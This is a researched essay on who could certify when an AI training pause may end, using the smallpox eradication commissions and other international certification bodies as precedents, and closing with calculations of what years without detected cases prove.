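# International bodies that certify scientific or technical readiness, as precedents for ending an AI pause

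## Why an AI pause needs someone to judge when it can end

An AI pause is an agreed halt or cap on training more capable AI systems, meant to last until stated conditions hold. Developers train a model, giving it its abilities, by running enormous amounts of computation over data. Training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips, which inspectors can count, so most proposals start with training. People could generally keep using existing systems, but they would give up the next, stronger generation and whatever it might have done for medicine, science or incomes.

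That loss explains why few proposals would stop the whole field for good. The usual argument for a pause is that developers are learning to build capable systems faster than anyone is learning to make them safe. A pause would give safety work time to catch up, especially work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. If that is the reason for a pause, it should end when the safety work has succeeded rather than on a fixed date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who know when an agreement will lapse can spend the time until then preparing to speed up.

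Most proposals for an AI pause have an exit condition, something that must be true before the restriction eases or ends, and it usually concerns safety. The campaign group PauseAI wanted to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) proposed that a new international agency approve large training runs, and accepted that approval should never come if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would lift the prohibition once there was "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

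*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and that ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the ceiling, so the cap is well below the present frontier. The halt could last decades. Finke quotes three of the conditions for lifting it: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution". These conditions are sensible, but someone would have to decide when a consensus is established,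 which controls are strong and how much caution is due, and the states that had given up the most by pausing would have strong reasons to contest those decisions.

### How treaties end, and what Finke recommends

Finke looked for a model in eight treaty regimes. Four concern nuclear weapons or defences against them: the START agreement on strategic arms, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The other four are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer with its Montreal Protocol. None has criteria for ending the treaty as a whole, though some have time limits and all give a state some way to leave. START had a fifteen-year term with the option of five more, and either side could withdraw on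 six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a similar clause in 2002. North Korea invoked the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise its departure. These clauses are meant for a state that wants to leave while the danger persists, and do not cover the case where the danger has passed.

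This result concerns only whole treaties. Governments have often ended a particular measure within a treaty, or an emergency public health measure, after a technical body reported that some condition held. Finke lists the Montreal Protocol as a treaty without an exit, yet its members ended one of its exemptions this way.

Finke argues that a good exit condition has four properties. The most important is accuracy: the condition should track whether the risk has fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to only technically satisfy it and opponents of AI try to keep the restriction in place. The second is preserving sovereignty, since a state that sees no plausible way out is more likely to cheat. Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition holds, using evidence that all the signatories trust. Precedent, which Finke ranks last, means that something similar has worked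 before. A condition can do well on some of these properties and badly on others. A fixed time limit is very easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but Finke rates its accuracy low. Finke rates progress in safety and preparedness high for accuracy, low for precedent, and in between for verifiability. The low rating for precedent seems a little harsh if one counts decisions below the level of a whole treaty.

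Finke also considers handing the decision to a council of experts, but it is hard to decide what to ask them. The signatories could ask for an overall forecast, such as the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Such a forecast would address the main concern directly, but states weigh the dangers differently from one another and from any council, and would resent being bound by its answer. The signatories could instead ask whether anyone has solved a set of narrower problems, modeled on the prize problems in mathematics. Narrow tests are easier to agree on, but they are also easier to pass for the wrong reasons. In one exercise that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people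 managed all ten within five days, so certifying the system on the first result would have been a mistake.

Finke recommends postponing the choice of exit conditions for a cap on training computation signed by the NATO states and China. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would write the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The signatories would then have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke bases this notice period on the fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre, reasoning that the signatories must be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

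The plan openly acknowledges how little anyone can specify now. Its weak point is the fifth year, when the restriction apparently expires unless there is agreement to extend it. A deadlock over the conditions could therefore end the restriction without anyone having found that anything was safe. A state that wanted the cap gone could cause this just by continuing to object to the drafts.

### What company leaders committed to in 2026

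In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not say who would decide when to use those tools or when to stop using them.

On 12 September, the heads of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The occasion was an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He argued that current models are a rich object of study, and that an extra year or two spent on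 alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But pacing, in his plan, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The embedded evaluators are the only part of the plan that Anthropic committed itself to. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz observed that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" or "oversight" meant. The evaluators are the nearest thing in the plan to an independent judge. Amodei wanted them to check that a company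 keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, but their approval would not end any restriction.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that the company proposing the pace was also winning the race. The White House accord of 29 September, which six AI companies signed, did not settle that worry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary document about internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

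A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would give the role of judge to a domestic body. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The pause would end once the rules existed, which is much easier to verify than safety but a much weaker condition. The government would face the harder judgement later, when deciding whether to approve each system. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Congress of the time.

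In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The essay outlines legislation that would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It also proposes a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a markedly stronger new model to improve its successors. A "qualified agency" could lengthen the period.

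Anthropic's own steps, described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), were smaller. The company would try a 14-day waiting period. It had also delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, and would postpone it further if necessary. This delay resembles a very small pause with an exit condition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that Anthropic now required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. The passage does not define the standard or name anyone outside the company who would confirm that Anthropic had met it.

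Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group's modelling produced wide distributions. At the median, a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, because solving the safety problem will probably take many years and the American lead over China is far shorter.

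The two also disagree about how much should depend on judgements of safety. Amodei would have the government block models whose capabilities outrun their safeguards. Lifland supports giving it that power but expects contested judgement calls, given the state of risk-assessment science, and has more confidence in caps on the computation that companies spend on AI research. Such a cap has the advantage that officials only have to measure computation while it is in force. But deciding whether to lift it requires a judgement of safety, and Lifland's own goal, to hold off dangerous systems until "we know with high confidence" how to build them safely, requires someone to decide when that point has been reached.

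In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If that doubt is right, evaluators could correctly confirm that a company follows its safety practices while the risks remain unacceptable.

On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. That is a condition for starting a pause, but none of the company leaders had named a body to judge when one could end.

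### Criterion, finding and decision

States could agree to a halt first and decide later how to end it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) calls the halt "red-lighting" and the approval of further steps "green-lighting", and thinks green-lighting is much harder to organise between rival states. An international body that evaluates a model may need to see algorithms that the model's owners consider secret. But if some development continues despite the halt, or the halt cannot last, deciding how to approve further steps could soon become urgent.

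The question of "when it is safe to resume" has three parts: a criterion, a technical finding and a decision. The criterion is what has to be true before the pause can end. The technical finding is a certifying body's judgment of whether the criterion has been met. The decision is what governments then do, and under a treaty it usually belongs to the Parties, the states that the treaty binds. People who argue about an AI pause often fail to separate the three. "Scientific consensus", for example, sounds like both a criterion and a finding, but some body still has to report that the consensus exists. Finke's organisation would draft the criterion, obtain the Parties' consent, and then determine whether the criterion has been met. In Anthropic's six-week delay, the company set the standard, and apparently also judges its own progress and decides when to start.

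Governments may have good reasons to continue a restriction after experts report that the condition for ending it has been met, or to end it before then. They can do either openly if the experts' finding is in a separate document from the decision. When the same people make both the finding and the decision, pressure over the decision tends to influence the finding.

International bodies have handled these tasks for decades in other fields, with very different effects. Four of the precedents ended or eased a restriction or a protective measure:

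- An expert commission certified in December 1979 that smallpox was gone, and after the World Health Assembly accepted the finding in 1980, countries could drop routine vaccination and the vaccination certificates they had demanded of travellers.
- A similar commission found in 2015 that one of the three types of wild poliovirus had disappeared, and in 2016 more than 150 countries withdrew the part of the oral vaccine that protected against it.
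- In outbreaks such as Ebola, health authorities wait a set number of days without a new case before they declare the outbreak over, while for international emergencies an expert committee advises the head of the World Health Organization, who decides.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considers every year whether it can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use, and a state that obtains this conclusion can receive lighter routine inspections.

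Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, expert findings led to a tighter restriction. The Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, the chemicals then common in spray cans and refrigerators, but exempted asthma inhalers. The treaty's members ended that exemption as their expert panel found CFC-free inhalers ready. A mistake by the panel would have left patients without medicine, while the danger with smallpox was that people would lose protection from the disease.

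In two cases, governments did not follow the experts' lead. The ozone treaty's expert panel assessed requests to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide, but the treaty's member governments did not always accept its findings. Scientists at the International Whaling Commission developed a method for setting safe catch limits, but the commission kept its moratorium on commercial whaling.

The IAEA's peer safety reviews have always been advisory. Foreign experts examine a country's reactors or its regulator at that country's invitation, as they did with Japan's regulator in 2007, four years before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

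## How the smallpox commissions set their criterion and chose their judges

The variola virus, which causes smallpox, spreads directly from person to person. The World Health Organization (WHO) made its eradication a global goal in 1959 and intensified the campaign in 1967. Governments would stop routine vaccination and stop requiring vaccination certificates from travellers only if they believed the disease was gone, and throughout the campaign many people doubted that eradication was possible.

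The WHO had some experience certifying the absence of a disease. It registered an area as free of malaria only after the area had gone three years without transmission and passed an inspection by a WHO team. Officials learned from such programmes that outsiders cannot establish the absence of a disease on their own. They have to rely on the national authorities' records and can at best assess how good those records are. A mistake about malaria in one area also had fairly local consequences, whereas a mistake about smallpox would lead the whole world to stop vaccinating.

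The WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit, the small Geneva staff that ran the campaign, therefore wanted judges who were independent of both the country under review and the WHO, which had an obvious interest in success. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the campaign's official history, describes how the unit found them. The history openly describes several mistakes, but it is an insiders' account. Frank Fenner, who chaired the final commission, wrote it with D. A. Henderson and Isao Arita, who led the unit one after the other, and two colleagues.

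### What counted as eradication

In 1962 the WHO's director-general suggested that a country could consider smallpox eradicated if three years passed without a case after a satisfactory vaccination programme. Under this criterion, someone would have had to judge whether the programme was satisfactory. In 1967 a scientific group dropped the reference to vaccination and asked only whether the disease was still spreading. In 1971 the WHO's Expert Committee on Smallpox Eradication adopted the lasting definition, "the elimination of clinical illness caused by variola virus".

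The biology of smallpox allowed the committee to base its criterion on clinical illness, meaning illness with visible symptoms. No animal carried the virus. People who caught it without falling ill were rare and did not pass it on, and it did not lie dormant in those who had recovered. If nobody was ill with smallpox, nobody was spreading it, so search teams only had to look for people with an obvious rash. The same criterion would fail for plague, which also lives in animals, or for tuberculosis, which can stay in the body for years without causing symptoms.

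Some experts wanted the criterion to also require laboratories to destroy their stocks of the virus. The WHO decided against this because nobody could check every laboratory freezer in the world. The criterion remained verifiable, but it did not cover laboratory stocks, a source of infection that caused an outbreak in 1978.

The committee also wrote that the word "eradication" could apply only to a whole continent, because smallpox crossed borders easily. This proved impractical. Commissions certified Indonesia in 1974, during a huge epidemic in India, and western Africa in 1976, when Ethiopia still had cases. Officials began to use "elimination" or "interruption of transmission" when they meant a single country.

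### Two years without a case

The definition came with a waiting period that had to pass without a detected case before anyone could declare the disease gone. In countries that were actively looking for cases, the period was at least two years. The committee reasoned that reasonably good surveillance would find any remaining pocket of infection within 12 months, so two years left a margin.

*The Certification of Eradication* calls the choice of two years arbitrary and acknowledges that the 1967 group adopted it without much discussion. The evidence for it came from Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, where outbreaks came to light between 10 and 34 weeks after transmission had apparently stopped, well within the two-year period.

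Another chapter of the history, *Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*, describes a harder case, Malawi. The country reported its last case in December 1969. In April 1972 Ziaul Islam, a WHO epidemiologist, found 48 people in a remote part of the south with scars from smallpox they had caught between April 1970 and February 1971. The health services had missed transmission that continued for up to 14 months after their last reported case, and Islam discovered it 28 months after that case. A two-year wait counted from December 1969 would have ended before his discovery. A certificate issued then would have been true, because the outbreak had died out by itself some ten months earlier, but its signatories would not have known about the outbreak. A commission did not come to Malawi until 1978, which left a much larger margin.

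An absence of cases is more convincing the longer it lasts and the higher the surveillance sensitivity, which is the probability that a monitoring system would detect the hazard if it were present. A long wait can partly make up for poor surveillance. Smallpox needs a steady supply of people who have neither had it nor been vaccinated, so a chain of infection that lasted for years would produce many hundreds of cases, and even a poor reporting system would probably detect some. Where searching had been intensive, a shorter wait would be enough. After the last cases in South Asia, the unit thought one year would be enough in countries with active surveillance, but it kept the requirement at two years for safety.

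### The evidence a country had to submit

Before a commission arrived, the government prepared a country report with help from WHO staff. This was the dossier, the evidence that a state under review submits to the certifying body. It covered the number of clinics and how regularly they reported, the most recent outbreaks and the response to them, and the results of searches and laboratory tests. The aim was to show that if smallpox had been present, someone would have reported it.

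In the last countries to have the disease, searchers went from house to house. *Certification by International Commissions*, also from the official history, reports that in India about 152,000 searchers, supervisors and assessors covered 668,000 villages, or 99 per cent of the total, in October and November 1976. The assessors went back to 107,000 villages and found that search teams had visited 97 per cent of them. They also questioned three million households, of which 86 per cent had seen a searcher. The search found 41,485 cases of chickenpox and none of smallpox. People often confused the two diseases, so a search that found so much chickenpox was unlikely to have missed smallpox.

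From 1974, Indian health offices kept rumour registers between searches, listing every suspected case of smallpox, and later every case of fever with a rash, for qualified staff to investigate. They recorded almost two million cases in 1976, none of them smallpox. Rumours from outside the health service could be just as valuable. In 1971 the Indian government and the WHO learned of serious outbreaks in a refugee camp in West Bengal because an American epidemiologist had noticed smallpox cases in a television news film.

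Rewards addressed a different problem, which was that officials hid cases. The idea came from Indonesia, where local officials had suppressed reports for fear of punishment. In parts of India, a health officer who reported a case was in effect admitting that his vaccination campaign had been careless, and his superiors might transfer him for it. A reward showed that the government wanted to hear about cases, and junior staff who wanted the money bypassed officers who kept quiet. The sums rose as cases grew rarer, until in 1978 the WHO offered $1,000, which nobody ever collected, for the first confirmed case anywhere that had spread from person to person.

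The reward also gave assessors an easy way to test the search teams. Because its value changed from time to time, the amount a villager named showed how recently the news had reached the village. Before 1973, some vaccinators in India had quietly vaccinated everyone around a case without reporting it, hoping the outbreak would subside. To guard against such concealment, Indian officials required staff from 1976 to send laboratory specimens from any outbreak of a blistering disease that had prompted this kind of vaccination, even by mistake.

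### Reading the scars

In countries where intensive surveillance had lapsed years before, teams looked for facial scars left by smallpox. Variola major, the severe form of the disease, permanently scarred the faces of about 70 per cent of its survivors in Asia. Teams counted anyone with five or more depressed facial scars at least two millimetres wide and asked when the person had been ill. A scarred child born after the supposed last case would have been strong evidence that smallpox had continued to spread.

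The surveys had a built-in check on the teams' work. Teams in western Africa examined children up to age 15, and the older ones had been alive when smallpox was still common. Some of them should have had scars, so a team that found none was probably not looking properly. In 1975 and early 1976 the teams examined 6.5 million people in 15 countries and found more than 8,000 with pockmarks but none under age six, as one would expect if the last case had occurred in 1970.

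The commission in Burma certified the country even though its own survey cast doubt on the national one. National teams had examined 1.97 million children aged 5 to 14 and reported no pockmarks. The commission's members then saw about 58,000 people and found 399 with pockmarks, 14 of them under 14. Those 14 were among about 34,000 children, and at that rate the national teams should have found several hundred cases. Commissions often chose places with a history of smallpox, so the true figure was probably lower, but zero is hard to believe. *Certification by International Commissions* suggests that the national teams had misunderstood what counted as a pockmark. The commission relied on its own survey and the other surveillance records, and found no sign of smallpox after 1969. This seems reasonable, though it meant setting aside by far the largest survey in the dossier.

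Dating the scars was another weak point. According to the history, most villagers remembered precisely when someone had fallen ill. But a later survey in Malawi found three possible cases, including a girl, who had reportedly caught smallpox in September 1972, well after the hidden outbreak had supposedly ended. Investigators never established what illness these patients had had, and concluded that the dates people gave in that area were unreliable. They may have been right, but commissions elsewhere had accepted the same kind of testimony when it suggested that the disease had ended early.

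Scars were of little use where people had caught variola minor, a much milder form of smallpox. In Somalia, only 7 per cent of patients had five or more facial pockmarks a year after recovery. Health workers there and in Ethiopia collected thousands of specimens from people who appeared to have chickenpox, in case some had smallpox.

Part of the case that smallpox was gone from western Africa required no new survey. Surveillance had declined sharply after American assistance ended in 1972, and the records since then were thin. But health workers had noticed outbreaks of Lassa fever and Ebola, two rare and often fatal diseases, and in 1970 and 1971 they had found eight cases of human monkeypox, which closely resembles smallpox. News of the serious outbreaks had reached local staff within six months and national officials within twelve. If smallpox had persisted, they should have heard of it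 within about a year, and by 1976 six years had passed without a known case.

The monkeypox cases were few and remote, so finding them took sensitive surveillance, but all eight were found before that surveillance declined, so they show little about the years that followed. The delays in detecting Lassa fever and Ebola are less informative than they look, since nobody could measure the delay for an outbreak that was never detected. The long interval matters more because, as Henderson pointed out in a 1976 memorandum, smallpox could have survived for years across the region only by infecting a large number of people, most of whom would have scars.

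### From Brazil to Indonesia

The unit called its panels of judges international commissions. The first went to South America in August 1973, and it was a poor start. Brazil was the main country under review, yet its government insisted that its own secretary of public health, Alfredo Bica, be the chairman. Several other members had also worked on the eradication programme. The unit had not given the commission a detailed plan, and its members examined the records rather superficially. They correctly declared smallpox gone, but recommended that the continent carry on vaccinating much as before, which suggests that they did not fully trust their own finding.

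The unit changed its approach for Indonesia in April 1974. It asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because smallpox from Indonesia would threaten them first and their experts would be hard to satisfy. Both nominees arrived doubting that Indonesia was free of smallpox. One had recently heard rumours of cases in northern Sumatra, and the other thought the disease was almost certainly circulating in the slums of Jakarta. The unit was pleased, because other countries would be more likely to believe a certificate they had signed.

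After some debate, the commission also included Julie Sulianti Saroso, the Indonesian official in charge of controlling communicable diseases. She told the others to "go anywhere, with anyone, and make any inquiries" they chose, and the government let them. The commission split into teams, spent about two weeks in the areas most likely to harbour smallpox, including northern Sumatra and Jakarta, and found none.

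The chairman, Paul Wehrle, was an American paediatrician who had visited Indonesia as a WHO consultant in August 1973 to help the government prepare its evidence. He reported then that he was personally convinced transmission had stopped. His knowledge of the programme made him an efficient chairman, but he was judging evidence he had helped to plan, and he had already stated his conclusion. The history treats the arrangement as a success, and the unit repeated it in India and Ethiopia.

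Later commissions followed most of the Indonesian pattern. The chairman was never a national of a country under review, and the unit stopped appointing local officials except for special reasons. An Indian military doctor joined the commission for India and Bhutan, for example, because foreigners could not enter some areas. The unit looked for people who would judge critically and whose own governments respected them, and it usually included one or two from the countries most at risk. In all, 76 experts from 48 countries served.

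Most commission members could spare only three or four weeks, so they worked as auditors. They spent two or three days in the capital reading the country report, then went in small groups to the places with the weakest records or the greatest risk. They alone decided which villages and clinics to visit each day.

A commission could reach only two verdicts. It could say that it was satisfied that smallpox was gone, or that it would be satisfied once the country had taken specific measures and found no further cases. Members with doubts therefore had to say what would resolve them, so a commission could not withhold approval indefinitely because of general unease, and a government that failed would know exactly what it still had to do.

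It also tilted the process towards approval, and all nine commissions that met between 1973 and 1977 certified their countries. One reason is that the unit decided when a country was ready for a visit, and did much of the rejecting beforehand by asking for more searches. In India, a national commission toured the country as a rehearsal a few months before the international one. This filtering probably prevented embarrassing failures. But it left the decision about readiness to the unit that ran the campaign, whose interest in success was the reason outside judges were needed.

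### The Global Commission

By 1977 regional certificates were not going to be enough, because some countries had never had a WHO programme and others were at war or closed to WHO staff. If the WHO's smallpox unit decided what evidence each of these countries had to provide, critics could say that it was judging its own work. In October 1977 the WHO asked 17 outside experts to set the requirements. They met two weeks before the last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill, in the Somali town of Merca on 26 October. Early in 1978 most of the experts became members of the Global Commission for the Certification of Smallpox Eradication.

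The experts required stronger evidence from countries where the risk was higher. Countries where smallpox had been endemic since 1967 generally needed a visit from an international commission. A second group, including China, Iran and Thailand, needed only a visit by selected experts, and a third group had to send detailed reports. The remaining countries only had to sign a statement that they had been free of smallpox for at least two years. Seventy-nine countries went through one of the special procedures, 63 of them with an international commission.

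The Global Commission was less independent than its purpose suggests. Henderson, who had led the WHO unit until February 1977, was a member, as were the heads of the national campaigns in Somalia and Nepal. Arita, who had succeeded Henderson, was its secretary, and his staff drafted the final report. From 1978 the Commission's members also sat on almost all the international commissions, so they knew the evidence first-hand but were partly reviewing their own findings. Its credibility probably benefited more from including experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, India and eventually China, whose governments had little reason to cover for one another.

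In December 1978 South Africa's report arrived without laboratory results from its chickenpox cases, so the commission postponed its decision. It certified the country the following April, after laboratories had tested the first 100 specimens and found no smallpox.

The Horn of Africa was the hardest region to search. *The Completion of Global Certification*, the chapter on the final stage, describes how the Somali army overran the Ogaden, a desert region of Ethiopia, in July 1977, while smallpox was still spreading in southern Somalia. Ethiopia's search teams had to leave the area. Guerrillas had already kidnapped a WHO epidemiologist, who turned up in northern Somalia a week later.

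The WHO then organised searches from the Somali side, with the agreement of the guerrilla movement that controlled the area. It hired many of the same local workers who had searched for the Ethiopian programme. They reported many rumours, probably too many, because they had gone unpaid since that programme stopped and each new rumour helped keep them employed. Experienced staff checked the rumours and found no continuing transmission.

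Four of the 151 specimens from the Ogaden still raised doubts because they contained what looked like small numbers of pox viruses. Two contained the vaccine virus, since workers had been lifting scabs with needles that they had also used for vaccinating. An epidemiologist traced the third patient and ruled out smallpox. Nobody could re-examine the fourth, but months of searching in the district turned up no cases.

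Officials had set and publicised 26 October 1979, exactly two years after the Merca case, as the target date for certifying the region. Four commissions toured Djibouti, Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia that month, met in Nairobi, and certified Africa at a ceremony on the target date. The evidence was strong by then, as none of the more than 2,700 specimens from Somalia since the start of 1978 contained smallpox. But a commission that wanted another three months would have had to ask for them when the WHO's director-general was already on his way.

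China was peaceful, but it had joined the WHO only in 1972, and as late as 1977 officials in Geneva knew little more about smallpox there than that it had disappeared around 1960. A WHO team visited in July 1979, its report became available in November, and the Global Commission certified China and Cambodia on 9 December.

The commission accepted an incomplete history. In 1984 the WHO learned of outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s, caused by variolators, who deliberately infected people with material from smallpox patients to make them immune. The certificate was still correct, because the outbreaks had ended more than a decade before it was issued. As in Malawi, enough time had passed that the gap in the evidence did not change the conclusion.

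At the same December meeting, the commission's members signed a declaration that smallpox was gone. On 8 May 1980 the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states vote, unanimously accepted the finding on behalf of all 155 members. It passed one resolution declaring smallpox eradicated and another endorsing the commission's recommendations for what to do next, so the governments dealt with the technical finding and the policy separately.

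After the last certificate, countries could stop vaccinating. The earlier regional certificates had changed little in practice. The commissions for Indonesia, Pakistan and much of Africa had all advised their countries to continue vaccinating, since the disease could still return from elsewhere.

### The virus in the laboratories

The virus itself still existed in 1980. The WHO had identified at least 76 laboratories with stocks of it between 1975 and 1977, and at least 14 still had some in July 1978. The WHO asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or transfer them to one of its collaborating centres, but it could not compel them to do so.

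The last cases of smallpox in the world occurred in a fatal outbreak in Birmingham, England, in August and September 1978. The outbreak was associated with virus that researchers at the city's university were using in experiments. Britain had been free of endemic smallpox since 1934. The 1971 definition disregarded "well-defined and contained importations", and the Global Commission decided that a laboratory escape belonged in the same category.

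If the commission had decided otherwise, the two-year wait would have restarted and run until the autumn of 1980, past the Assembly's vote. The decision fit the criterion's purpose, which was to establish whether smallpox was still spreading naturally. But the 1971 wording did not mention laboratories, so the commission had to interpret it when the campaign was nearly over.

The scabs kept by variolators were another possible source of smallpox. The commission that certified Afghanistan in 1976 admitted that it could not completely rule out future outbreaks from them, although laboratories had found no live virus in any sample collected there since 1970. In 1978 South Africa refused Fenner's request to destroy or transfer its laboratory stocks of the virus, and it kept them until December 1983, more than three years after the Assembly declared the world free of smallpox.

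## How to calculate what an absence of detected cases proves

The smallpox commissions chose their two-year wait by judgement, but one can calculate how much a period without detected cases proves. The calculation starts from the probability p, estimated before any search, that the hazard is present, and the surveillance sensitivity S, which is the chance that a search would find it if it were present.

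### From silence to a probability

Suppose that 1,000 countries each have a 50 per cent chance of still having a disease, and that a year of surveillance has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it where it is present. About 500 countries have the disease, and surveillance detects it in 450 of them and misses it in 50. Those 50 report no cases, and neither do the 500 countries without the disease, so 500 of the 550 countries reporting no cases are free of it. A year without detected cases therefore raises the probability that a country is free of the disease from 50 to 91 per cent.

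The same steps give a general formula. With probability 1 − p the hazard is absent and there is nothing to find. With probability p(1 − S) it is present and the search misses it. These add up to 1 − pS, the total probability of silence, so

probability of absence after finding nothing = (1 − p) / (1 − pS)

The formula leaves out false alarms, which is reasonable when a laboratory checks every positive result.

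Repeated searching increases sensitivity. If one year's search has a probability s of finding a hazard that is present, then n independent years all miss it with probability (1 − s)^n, and the sensitivity of the whole period is 1 − (1 − s)^n. The same formula works for n villages or n people. If s is 90 per cent, two years without a detection have a combined sensitivity of 99 per cent and, from an even prior, give a 99 per cent probability that the hazard is absent. If s is 30 per cent, two such years give only a 67 per cent probability of absence, and it takes about 13 years to reach 99 per cent.

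The result also depends on the prior. Someone who initially thought it 90 per cent likely that the disease was still present would be only 92 per cent sure of its absence after two years with no detected cases at the higher sensitivity.

Often nobody can defend a particular prior, and statisticians can then use the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence. This is because a failure rate of r produces no failures in n trials with probability (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when r is close to 3/n, provided n is more than about 30.

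If the 2,700 smallpox-free specimens from Somalia had been a random sample of rash illnesses, the rule would put the share caused by smallpox below about 1 in 900, but it could never put the share at zero. To conclude that smallpox was gone and not just rare, the commission also had to know that the disease cannot persist without making people visibly ill.

### Blind spots and reintroduction

The formula for repeated searches holds only if each year's search has an independent chance of finding the hazard. It fails if the same obstacle keeps searchers away from the same places every year. Let b be the probability that the hazard, if present, is somewhere that no search reaches. After many years without a detection, searchers have ruled out everywhere else, and the probability that the hazard is absent levels off at (1 − p)/(1 − p + pb). The table assumes a prior probability of 50 per cent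 and compares good surveillance, poor surveillance, and good surveillance with a 10 per cent blind spot.

| Silent years | 90% sensitivity a year | 30% sensitivity a year | 90% a year, but b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 59% | 84% |
| 2 | 99% | 67% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 86% | 91% |
| 13 | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

With the blind spot, years 3 to 13 together add less than one percentage point. To reach 99 per cent, someone would have to search the unsearched places until b fell to about 1 per cent.

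Waiting makes a missed hazard less likely only if the hazard changes. The hidden smallpox outbreak in Malawi died out, and in other places infected people travelled to where health workers could see them. A vial of virus in a forgotten freezer does neither, so years without a case are almost no evidence that no such vials remain.

Reintroduction also limits confidence that a disease is absent. Suppose there is a probability r each year that a traveller brings the disease back, and surveillance has a yearly sensitivity S. Each year without a detected case removes roughly a fraction S of the remaining probability that the disease is present, and travel adds r to it. The two effects balance when that probability is about r(1 − S)/S. If r is 1 per cent and S is 30 per cent, confidence levels off just below 98 per cent and never reaches the 99 per cent that would take 13 years without reintroduction.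 If r stays the same and S is 90 per cent, the probability that the disease is present levels off at only about 0.1 per cent.

### Estimating sensitivity with scenario trees

Vets met this problem early, because a country that wants to export animals may have to show that its herds are free of a disease. They could either run a large representative survey or ask experts for an overall opinion of many untidy sources. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) gives a way to quantify the evidence from the untidy sources. Each source gets a scenario tree, a diagram of every step between an infection and a confirmed report, with a probability at each branch. Multiplying along the branches gives the chance of detecting one infected animal or herd. Combining these chances across all the animals, and then across all the sources, gives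 S.

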